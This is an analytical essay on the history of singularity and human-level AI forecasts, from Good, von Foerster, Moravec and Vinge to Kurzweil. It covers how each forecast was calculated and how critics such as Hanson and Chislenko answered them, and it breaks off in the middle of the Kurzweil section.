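# When experts expected a technological singularity, and why many thought thirty years optimistic

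## What a singularity forecast dates and how it is made

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machines smarter than people drive change too fast for people to predict or follow. Writers have put dates on it since the early 1960s, and most of the dates that became popular were fifteen to thirty years ahead. Many academics and people in the industry responded that thirty years was optimistic. Judging between them requires knowing what each forecast dated, because authors use the word "singularity" for different things.

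The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops having a value, usually because it grows to infinity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) gives the standard example of a constant divided by a number that shrinks toward zero, which makes the result grow without limit. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) applied the word to human history in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend. He recalled a conversation about how technology was progressing ever faster and changing the way people live, which he wrote gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not go on.

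Ulam used no quotation marks and did not say which of the two men came up with the word, though later writers, including Kurzweil, present the sentence as von Neumann's own. The remark contains no date and no mention of thinking machines. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge noticed the absence of machines in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he wrote that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind.

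### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good introduced thinking machines into the idea of a singularity. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concludes that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

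The argument only briefly covers why the machine should be able to design something better than itself, and not merely something better than people would have designed. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills in this step in *The Singularity*. The machine is better than people at designing machines, so it can produce one better than the best machine people can produce. People produced the first machine, so that machine can produce one better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

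Good also had to explain how a machine as intelligent as a person would lead to one far more intelligent. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good accepted the economic point but replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, twice the money would fairly probably produce an ultraintelligent one. He gave no calculation for this, but the intuition behind it appears in his earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). There he thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would produce the latent intelligence of a human baby, and a small percentage more would produce that of a baby Newton. People could then educate the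 machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

In a note to that essay, Good wrote that "explosive" meant far faster than anything that had happened before in any science, which is still a finite rate. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it probably did not. One of the volume's editors added that some scientific problems might delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

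The argument gives a reason to think each machine can design a better one, but leaves open how much better and how soon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. For it to accelerate, each improvement must set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each sets off only half an improvement, the gains run 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their total never exceeds twice the first. The time per round depends on what the machines are improving. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a loop in which AI improves only AI software, one in which it also improves chip technology, and one in which it also expands chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory.

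### Three events under one word

Human-level AI, superintelligence and the singularity are three different events, but forecasts often treat them as one. Human-level AI can do the intellectual work a person can, though this definition doesn't specify which work or which person. According to the notes of an online seminar, the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, machines' abilities are also uneven, so the first machine to match people at every mental skill will be much better than people at many of them, and observers may find it "very super-human" when it arrives. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

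Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. He restates Good's argument as three premises: there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after that, and AI++ soon after that. Each premise holds only in the absence of "defeaters", such as disasters, a lack of interest or active prevention. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, and he calls both readings conservative. Under these readings, superintelligence could arrive half a century after a correctly predicted date for human-level AI, although others expect the step from AI+ to AI++ to take only days.

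The singularity is the third event, and the main writers define it differently. Good, who did not use the word, described a process, the explosion itself. For Vinge the event is the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence by any route, including computer networks, links between brains and computers, or biology. He calls it a singularity because "our models must be discarded" at that point. Abundant technology without superhuman minds would not count. Kurzweil means change so rapid that it tears the fabric of human history. He insists that growth rates stay finite throughout and only look infinite to people with unaided brains. He also thinks that people, despite the limits of their brains, can already reason abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life afterwards, and that they will understand far more once they merge with their technology. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil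 (2006) calls the singularity a future period. He expects human-level AI in 2029 and machine intelligence that vastly exceeds the biological kind only in the mid-2040s, so showing that 2045 is too early would not refute his 2029 forecast.

Yudkowsky sorted the field along the same lines in his post. Kurzweil's school believes in smooth accelerating curves, Vinge's in a point beyond which nobody can predict the future, and Good's in a feedback loop that speeds up progress. The three claims support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms, and the conflict directly affects forecast dates. Someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to the year 2099 is assuming that smarter-than-human machines will not change the curve. If Good is right, they will make it steeper, and if Vinge is right, nobody can predict what they will do.

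Chalmers prefers Good's intelligence explosion as the core sense of "singularity". The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), a critic of the singularity hypothesis, takes it to assert a fundamental discontinuity in history, after which people's fate depends largely on how they deal with artificial agents. Even careful authors mix different events when they give dates. Chalmers, for example, lists Good's date for an ultraintelligent machine together with Vinge's for greater-than-human intelligence, Yudkowsky's for a singularity and Kurzweil's for human-level AI.

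### The form of a forecast

A forecast can be a single year, a range, or a probability by some date. In 1962 Good gave a single year, 1978, "for what it is worth". Vinge gave a range, saying he would be surprised by anything before 2005 or after 2030. By 1965 Good had switched to a probability. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

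A forecast can give a single year, a range or a probability, and each should be judged differently. A single year is almost certain to be wrong, so it is more useful to measure how far off it was. A range is wrong if the event comes before it starts or after it ends. A forecast that gives an event a 55 per cent chance is not proved wrong when the event doesn't happen, because that outcome had a 45 per cent chance. Good's forecast of 1978 was wrong. His 1965 forecast was a statement of probability with no exact figure, so the fact that the event didn't happen is not enough to prove it wrong.

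In this debate, a forecast is "optimistic" if its date is too early, whether or not the outcome would be good. Vinge's forecast is optimistic in this sense if the singularity comes later than he expected, even though he named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result. Chalmers uses the word the same way when he reports his sense that most neuroscientists find the dates for a full emulation of the brain "overoptimistic".

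### Distance and rate

Forecasters reach their dates in two broad ways. A proximity estimate starts from how close current systems seem to the goal: someone watches a program hold a conversation and concludes that ten more years should do it. A discovery-rate estimate starts from how fast advances arrive and how many still seem to be needed. If a field makes one major advance every five years and needs six more, the answer is thirty years. The arithmetic behind both is

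years left = remaining distance ÷ rate of progress

Forecasters usually judge the rate by feel when they make a proximity estimate. In a discovery-rate estimate they state it explicitly, so others can check it against the record.

The economist Robin Hanson's *AI Progress Estimate* (2012) is a clear example of a forecast extrapolated from past progress. He guessed that, at least in the probability-related areas he knew best, AI research had covered about 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability in the previous twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, including the twenty already past.

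The method depends on an assumption about how much work the goal requires in total, because Hanson could not otherwise call twenty years of work 5 per cent of it. If the total is twice as large as he supposed, the same work comes to 2.5 per cent and the 400 years become 800. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by a research group that studies AI forecasts, he says that nobody has a good sense of how much research remains. He argues that if progress does not come in large lumps, people who don't know how much remains have little reason to think they are five years from finishing.

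The distance can also grow while the field advances. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that each solved challenge, from image recognition to the bar exam, widens people's understanding of what human-level AI involves, so the goal recedes almost as fast as research approaches it. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* raises a related worry that some subfields important to the goal may not exist yet, in which case nobody is counting the work they will need.

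Suppose, for example, that 60 advances remain and researchers make two a year, so the goal is thirty years away. After ten years they have made 20 of the advances, 40 remain, and the forecast should drop to twenty years. But if the decade's work also revealed 20 requirements that nobody had listed, 60 remain again and the forecast is still thirty years. If this happens every decade, a forecaster can keep predicting "thirty years" in good faith, even while measuring the rate correctly each time.

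### Four patterns of progress

Dividing distance by rate is this simple only if the rate stays constant. If an index of machine ability is 1 today and reaches about 2 in ten years, its later values depend heavily on the pattern of growth.

| Pattern | Today | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | Year 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 256 |
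| Hyperbolic | 1 | 2 | infinite | – | – | – |
| Logistic, ceiling of 17 | 1 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 16 |

Constant progress adds the same amount every decade. Exponential growth doubles in a fixed time, here ten years, and its value is finite in every year. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The hyperbolic index in the table reaches 2 after 10 years, 4 after 15, 8 after 17.5 and 16 after 18.75. These doubling times of 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 years and so on add up to 20 years, and calculating the index for year 20 with the formula, 20 ÷ (20 − years elapsed), would require dividing by zero. Logistic growth looks exponential at first and then levels off below a ceiling.

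Of the four formulas, only the hyperbolic one reaches infinity at a finite date. Any of them can still give a date for passing a fixed mark. The index reaches 8 in year 70 under constant progress, year 30 under exponential growth, about year 38 on the logistic curve and the middle of year 18 on the hyperbolic one. It reaches 20 in year 190 under constant progress, year 43 under exponential growth and year 19 on the hyperbolic curve, but never on the logistic one. A forecast date for human-level AI is always a date for passing a fixed mark, so it depends on where the mark is set. The same is true of a singularity on an exponential curve. Kurzweil places his in the "nearly vertical phase" of the growth, but an exponential curve has no particular year in which it turns vertical. The bend appears later when the curve is drawn on a larger scale.

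Exponential growth shortens forecasts considerably, even if the rate of progress never becomes infinite. Kurzweil tells of a Nobel laureate who thought self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that it would take a hundred years at today's pace, but replied that it would take only 25 because the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the work takes nearly 30 years. Kurzweil's figure is right if the rate instead doubles all at once at the start of each decade, including the first. He also holds that the doubling is itself speeding up.

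Growth can reach infinity by a finite date if computers speed up their own development. In a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes, computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time. Once the designers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the infinite series of doublings ends within four years. Chalmers adds that the known laws of physics rule out infinite growth, though perhaps not a rise far beyond human ability.

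Researchers disagree about how easily growth becomes hyperbolic. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that in most models of the time even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. A simple calculation supports him. If the index starts by growing 5 per cent a year, and its yearly gain rises in proportion to the square of its level, it becomes infinite in year 20. If the gain rises only as the level to the power 1.1, the index still becomes infinite, but in year 200. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that such growth is harder to get than recent economic modelling suggests, because the time for one trip round the feedback loop has to fall rapidly toward zero. If successive doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 3⅓, then 2½ (10 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), the doubling times fall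 toward zero too slowly for their sum to be finite. Growth then outpaces any exponential but doesn't become infinite at any finite date.

A hyperbolic fit to real data does not guarantee that anything will happen on the forecast date. World population followed a hyperbolic trend for a long time, and the formula gave 2026 as the date. *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) reports that falling fertility was already breaking the trend well before then.

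*Models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) describes a version in which the singularity is the inflexion point of a logistic curve, when progress is fastest and about to slow rather than run away. In the table, this point falls in year 40. Yudkowsky complained that a definition of this kind picks out a moment without giving any reason to care about it. A forecaster would also find it hard to tell a logistic curve from an exponential one early on. In year 10 the logistic index is 1.9 and the exponential index is 2.0, a difference that almost any measure of machine ability would miss.

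## The first dates and Vinge's thirty years, 1960 to 1998

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department published a paper in *Science* calculating that the number of people on Earth would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They called that date doomsday. Infinite population is a singularity in the mathematical sense, though the paper has nothing to do with thinking machines. They found the date by fitting a curve to past data and extending it, as Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge later did.

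### The doomsday equation

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food and space. This assumption produces the logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be different. People can communicate and band together against nature, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let growth per head rise with population:

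dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

Here N is the population, dN/dt is the number of people added per year, and a and k are constants to find from the data. If k is 1, a population twice as large adds four times as many people a year. Solving the equation gives a hyperbolic curve,

N = K ÷ (T − t)^k

in which t is the current year, K is another constant and T is the year when the bottom of the fraction reaches zero.

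The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, explains that the authors fitted this curve to twenty-four estimates of world population from the literature, the earliest for the time of Christ. The best fit had k very close to 1, and the full result was

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The date comes from the value of T, 2026.87. Multiplying 0.87 by 365 gives 317.55, and the 317th day of 2026 is Friday 13 November. The authors gave T an uncertainty of five and a half years either way, so nobody should have taken the exact day seriously. The curve fitted well, with a typical error of about 7 per cent over nearly two millennia.

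The formula went on fitting world population for a generation. Stuart Umpleby, who followed the forecast for decades, published an article in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes that population was ahead of the curve even in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. Yet the blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, dates the failure to the 1960s, when population growth slowed. Both accounts can be right. The growth rate implied by the formula is 0.99 divided by the number of years left before doomsday, which was 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 3 per cent in 1994 and 9 per cent in 2016. Population had risen above the curve by the time growth slowed, so the curve took decades to overtake it.

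The 13th of November 2026 passed uneventfully with about eight billion people alive, a number the formula had predicted for around 2004. For the start of 2026 it gave more than 200 billion. The forecast assumed that parents would go on having as many children, but the authors hoped they wouldn't and argued for cutting the birth rate to about half. The formula fitted the previous two thousand years well, which showed that the mechanism had worked in the past but not that it would continue. Alexander reads the equation as a loop in which more people produce more technology, which supports more people. On that reading, the slowdown in population growth cancelled a singularity that was already under way, though he suggests that AI might revive it if money can buy AI researchers.

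### Good's century and Michie's respondents

I. J. Good made his predictions without such a curve. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for an ultraintelligent machine, which allowed sixteen years. In 1965 he said that such a machine would more probably than not exist within the twentieth century, which allowed thirty-five years, but none existed when the century ended.

Good's colleagues were less hopeful on the whole. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists in or close to AI when a computing system would show adult human-level intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), fewer than a third expected it by 1992, almost a third chose 2022, and the rest expected it later. The median answer was fifty years. AI Impacts points out that these answers conflict with the common belief that early AI researchers made wildly optimistic predictions. It adds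 that later surveys usually found shorter waits.

The fifty-year figure is rough, because the recorded answers fall into only three groups: twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty. Respondents who chose fifty might have preferred thirty-five or sixty. The spread is more informative, since more than a third of respondents thought fifty years optimistic. Scepticism about short forecasts was therefore common among computer scientists long before "thirty years" became a familiar answer.

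### Moravec's brain calculation

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his forecast on calculation rather than opinion. He estimated how much computing the brain does, extended the trend in computer power per dollar, and worked out the year when an affordable machine would match the brain.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina processes about a million image points ten times a second, picking out edges and movements. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

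1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS, where one MIPS is a million instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every eighteen months in the 1980s and, it seemed to Moravec, every twelve months in the late 1990s. A single AI program in 1998 had about 500 MIPS to work with, so it needed 200,000 times more, or between 17 and 18 doublings. That would take until 2016 at one doubling a year, until 2024 at one every eighteen months, and until 2033 at one every two years. Moravec concluded that home computers would have the necessary power before 2030. He focused on home computers because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to do what a person can do. He expected humanlike machines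 to make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

An error in estimating the brain's computing power changes such a forecast only slightly. If the brain does ten times as much computing as Moravec thought, hardware needs only 3.3 more doublings, which would take between three and seven years. Sandberg, commenting on the paper, worked from the structure of the cortex instead and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He objected that the retina is unusual, being flat and highly specialised, and so a doubtful guide to the rest of the brain. Moravec replied that the retina's density of computation might be higher or lower than the brain's average. Even if Sandberg was right, the date would be only seven to thirteen years later.

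The assumption that AI advances in step with hardware matters far more. Moravec reported that many experienced AI researchers scoffed at a forecast of a few decades and found a few centuries more believable, because fifty years of work had barely produced the mental powers of an insect. He replied that slow computers had held the research back. General computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but researchers on tight budgets moved to smaller, cheaper machines, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. When this figure began to rise after 1990, computers could soon read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles along roads.

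He also pointed to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He estimated that it played chess with the power of a 3-million-MIPS computer, one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He took this as support for that figure, because Kasparov might plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction independently, and he could have found an equally plausible fraction to fit a different result.

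In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Hanson directly attacked the link between hardware and progress. Moravec's examples were chess, vision and speech, fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing power limited progress there. These researchers had chosen fields that they thought lacked knowledge, which somebody had to put into the program and faster computers would not supply. Moravec answered that human intuition needs both trillions of operations a second and a vast store of knowledge, and that a growing robot industry would gather the knowledge.

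Moravec illustrated this with a model of 1,000 researchers, each with a 100-MIPS computer whose price halves every year. The computers reach 100 million MIPS each in year 20. Dismissing all but ten researchers and spending the savings on hardware would bring the remaining computers to that level in year 14, but Moravec thought ten people could not do enough trial and error by then. Hanson replied that the model didn't include how many trials were needed or how fast researchers could make them. Without some penalty for having too many researchers at once, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. The exchange showed that Moravec's date for the mind depended on more than his hardware forecast. The discoveries also had to be finished by then, and he had no estimate of how many there were or how fast they were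 coming.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that John McCarthy, a founder of AI and his adviser at Stanford in the 1970s, thought existing computers were already fast enough. McCarthy held that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, and he jokingly put the number needed at two Newtons and three Einsteins. His estimate gives no date because it doesn't include how quickly those discoveries would come.

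### From a crash programme to a home computer

Moravec had been making such forecasts since the 1970s and was unusually open about how they changed. The following sequence comes from his own accounts.

| Forecast made | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 1 trillion | A million linked microprocessors, costing billions of dollars | Ten years after a crash programme began |
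| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer | About twenty years later |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | About 2028 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2038 |

The last two dates come from *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), where Moravec says that his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, put humanlike performance forty years ahead, and that the new book again put it forty years ahead. The predicted date had moved back ten years, but the target had also become harder to reach. Moravec's estimate for the brain had risen tenfold, because he now scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by neuron count, and the machine had to cost a tenth as much. Together these changes require a hundred times more computing per dollar, which takes ten years at eighteen months per doubling, the same length as the delay.

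In his 1998 paper, Moravec expected the hardware before 2030, but in the preface he expected humanlike competence around 2038. In between, he expected robots to match increasingly intelligent animals. *The Universal Robot*, an earlier paper of his, predicts machines with a reptile's abilities for 2000 to 2010, machines that learn like small mammals for the next decade, machines that imagine their actions in advance, as monkeys might, for the 2020s, and machines that reason like people for 2030 to 2040. He derived these evenly spaced dates by matching each animal's brain to the rising curve of computer power. In the 1998 preface, he called his timescale probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run.

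### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge took his date from the same trend. In a 1993 essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He cited *Mind Children* as his source for the steady progress of hardware.

Vinge described four routes. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely connected to computers that they would count as superhuman themselves. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge treated the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. This reason is weaker than it appears because, as he acknowledged, the first three routes depend largely on better hardware, so a failure of the hardware trend would block all three.

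The essay became famous as a prediction about AI, but Vinge thought the human routes, which he called intelligence amplification, were probably easier. He argued that people have already solved the hardest problems of building a mind, and that adding to what exists should be simpler than working out what a mind is and then building one. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. Of the projects he listed, the use of the Internet as a combined human and machine tool was moving fastest, and he thought it might bring about the singularity first.

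The essay doesn't calculate a year from the hardware trend. The closest it comes is Vinge's report of a workshop on building a thinking machine, held in August 1992 by the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. That means between 2002 and 2032, very close to the range Vinge gave for the singularity, 2005 to 2030. But he also expected many false starts in developing the software, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If hardware matched the brain only near the end of the workshop's range, Vinge's range left no time to develop the software.

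Vinge gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had complained to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" can be repeated every year without ever being wrong, and giving calendar years prevented this. Vinge didn't answer the rest of Platt's complaint, that people with similar confidence had already been wrong.

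Vinge named signs that would show whether the singularity was approaching. Machines would take over higher and higher kinds of work until the old predictions of true technological unemployment came true, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. He thought the singularity itself would probably come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it, and might transform the world within months or days.

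Vinge also described how he might be wrong. A minority at the 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed. If so, the brain might be ten billion times as powerful as the computers of the day, a gap of 33 doublings, or 66 years at the post-war pace. Computer performance might then level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. There would be a golden age of very powerful machines, but none would ever wake up.

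### The comments of 1998

Five years later Hanson tried to subject Vinge's idea to sustained criticism. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he invited 34 people to comment, including Good and Moravec. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed for two weeks in September on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

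Few of the commenters denied that machines could become as intelligent as people. Damien Broderick, who had written a book on the subject, dated the singularity to around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020. Yudkowsky wrote that 2005 to 2030 had been exactly his own guess. He also thought the singularity was good and practically inevitable. Vinge replied that he felt the appeal of this view, but that many successful ideologies had won followers with the same pair of claims, true or not.

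Alexander Chislenko's objection applies to every forecast described so far. He argued that people pay most attention to whatever quantity is about to peak. They first extrapolated population, which for a time obeyed a hyperbolic "law", and then energy use. When both had slowed, they turned to expansion into space, and before that had time to slow, they moved on to computer memory and speed. Vinge accepted that this pattern existed, but thought computing deserved attention more than the earlier quantities because it was plausibly connected with intelligence. Chislenko questioned that connection too. He argued that with a million times the memory and speed but no better design methods, a program with an insect's intelligence would run much faster but be no more intelligent.

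The philosopher Max More doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI, since cognitive scientists, who already have human-level intelligence, had not made anyone much smarter. He thought even a superintelligence would have to run experiments, raise money and work with slower people and institutions, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Hanson argued that researchers make the easy improvements first, leaving harder ones for later. Computers had made engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the chips they designed had become more complicated.

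Vinge defended his view with an analogy. People adapt thousands of times faster than animals, which rely on natural selection, because people can try out possibilities in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations faster still might bring a similar leap. In *Singularity* (1998), Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster, and he raised two objections. Progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and in the last century computers had become vastly faster with little effect on the rate of progress. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept superhuman machines and an unimaginable world within a billion years, but he wanted an argument for expecting both within decades, as Vinge did.

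Finney (1998), a participant in the discussion, argued on Vinge's behalf that computers might make little difference until their total power rivalled that of all human brains, which could happen within a few decades. Hanson replied that even if computers dominated the economy, growth at the existing pace would double output perhaps every two years, which might still be slower than what Vinge described. Hanson eventually gave up, concluding that Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and would not elaborate on or defend his opinions about how soon that would happen.

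That verdict is fair about the dates, but Vinge had made a more useful concession in his reply to Max More. He imagined an essay written in 2050 on why the singularity never came, and proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If the rule held, every thousandfold gain in hardware would add the same fixed amount to what software could do, so the exponential hardware growth behind Vinge's own forecast would produce only linear progress. He didn't claim that the rule was true. But when he ranked the possible futures that September, he put a very sudden takeoff first and, second, a world with no singularity because people never learned to manage complex software.

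He also suggested how to tell the two futures apart. If programmers kept engineering every step of their systems, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If the most powerful systems behaved more like animals, unpredictable but effective, the singularity was probably on its way. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that learn from data, and their makers can't fully predict what they will do, so by this test the evidence so far favours the singularity.

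### 2023 and 2030

Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023. By then the Internet had spread across the world, and language models could converse and write programs, but nobody had built an intelligence that experts generally accepted as greater than human. *Deep Dive The Coming Technological Singularity* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, reviewed the prediction and found opinions ranging from the belief that such a machine already existed in secret to the view that it was a pipe dream. Most AI researchers thought it was still some way off. In the 2023 survey listed by AI Impacts, with 1,714 participants, the median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2047.

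Hardware had not been the obstacle. In 2004 Moravec reported that Virginia Tech had spent about six million dollars linking 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that exceeded 10 trillion operations a second. This was his 1988 figure for the whole brain, but humanlike intelligence did not follow. By his revised figure, however, the machine had only a tenth of the necessary power, and it was not available for work on robots.

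Vinge was therefore wrong about the thirty years, but his range of dates ends seven years later, in 2030, which is still in the future as of December 2026.

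## Kurzweil's 2045 and the dispute over accelerating discovery, 1999 to 2010

Moravec and Vinge assumed that computers would keep improving at their usual pace, and Ray Kurzweil offered a general law to explain why they would. In 1999 he forecast human-level AI by 2029, thirty years ahead, and in 2005 he dated the singularity to 2045. In remarks reprinted in *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates*, he recalls that the first forecast led Stanford to organise a conference in 2000. By his account, most of the experts agreed that human-level AI would happen but expected it to take a century.

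### The law of accelerating returns

Under Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, an evolutionary process speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. He counts both biology and technology as evolutionary processes. DNA provided a reliable way to record the results of natural selection, and engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. People also spend more on improving a technology once it becomes profitable.

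Any single method eventually reaches its limits, so its progress follows a logistic, or S-shaped, curve. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil argues that another method then takes over, and that the successive curves add up to exponential growth. His main evidence is a plot of the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Electromechanical machines gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits, so Moore's law describes only the fifth method in the series. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

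The growth also got faster. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth, because the growth rate itself grows exponentially. It outpaces ordinary exponential growth but still has a finite value at every date.

He explains it with a short model. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W. That knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing people buy, which is V multiplied by spending, N:

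V = a × W

dW/dt = b × N × V

In Kurzweil's model, knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially if spending is constant, and double exponentially if spending also grows exponentially. His printed solution for the second case contains an algebra error. It has the square of time in the exponent, which would make the growth rate rise by only a fixed amount each year. Solving the equations correctly does give double exponential growth.

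The slip doesn't affect his dates, because he took them from a curve that he fitted directly to the 49 machines:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

This gives one calculation every 100,000 seconds for 1900 and about 2.5 billion calculations a second for 2000. The doubling time shrinks from four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000 and eight months by 2049.

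The second equation is the weak point because it assumes that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of useful knowledge, however much engineers already know. Paul Allen attacked this assumption in 2011. The curve, like von Foerster's population formula, is only fitted to past data.

### How Kurzweil reached 2029

To get a date from the curve, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing speed. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, which gave 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. His formula predicted that $1,000 would buy that speed in late 2023. By 2005 he had a second method, scaling up from working simulations of particular brain regions. Kurzweil (2006) explains in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that four such estimates fell between 10^14 and 10^16, and that he used the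 highest to be cautious. In his questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 around 2010 and $1,000 computers to reach it by 2020.

Hardware alone would therefore have put human-level AI well before 2029. The later date allows time for the software, which Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, expected to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and that researchers already had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and computers that could pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. To pass, a machine must exchange text messages with a judge who is also messaging people, and the judge must be unable to reliably pick out the machine.

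Going from two dozen regions to several hundred takes about four doublings, so one doubling every five years would have been enough. But the number of modelled regions doesn't measure how well anyone understands them, and understanding doesn't necessarily improve as fast as scans do. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) points out that Kurzweil argues only that software will develop fast in some sense. He never compares its speed with hardware's or measures it in years, so readers can't tell whether the software would be ready in time.

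Kurzweil also argued that the task was manageable because the human genome contains the design of the brain. Without its repetitions, he said, the genome would fit into 30 to 100 million bytes, about a billionth of the information in an adult brain. The biologist PZ Myers replied in 2010 that the genome is not a blueprint, because a brain grows through a long series of interactions between proteins, cells and their surroundings. Working out the brain from the genome, he argued, would require understanding all of those interactions.

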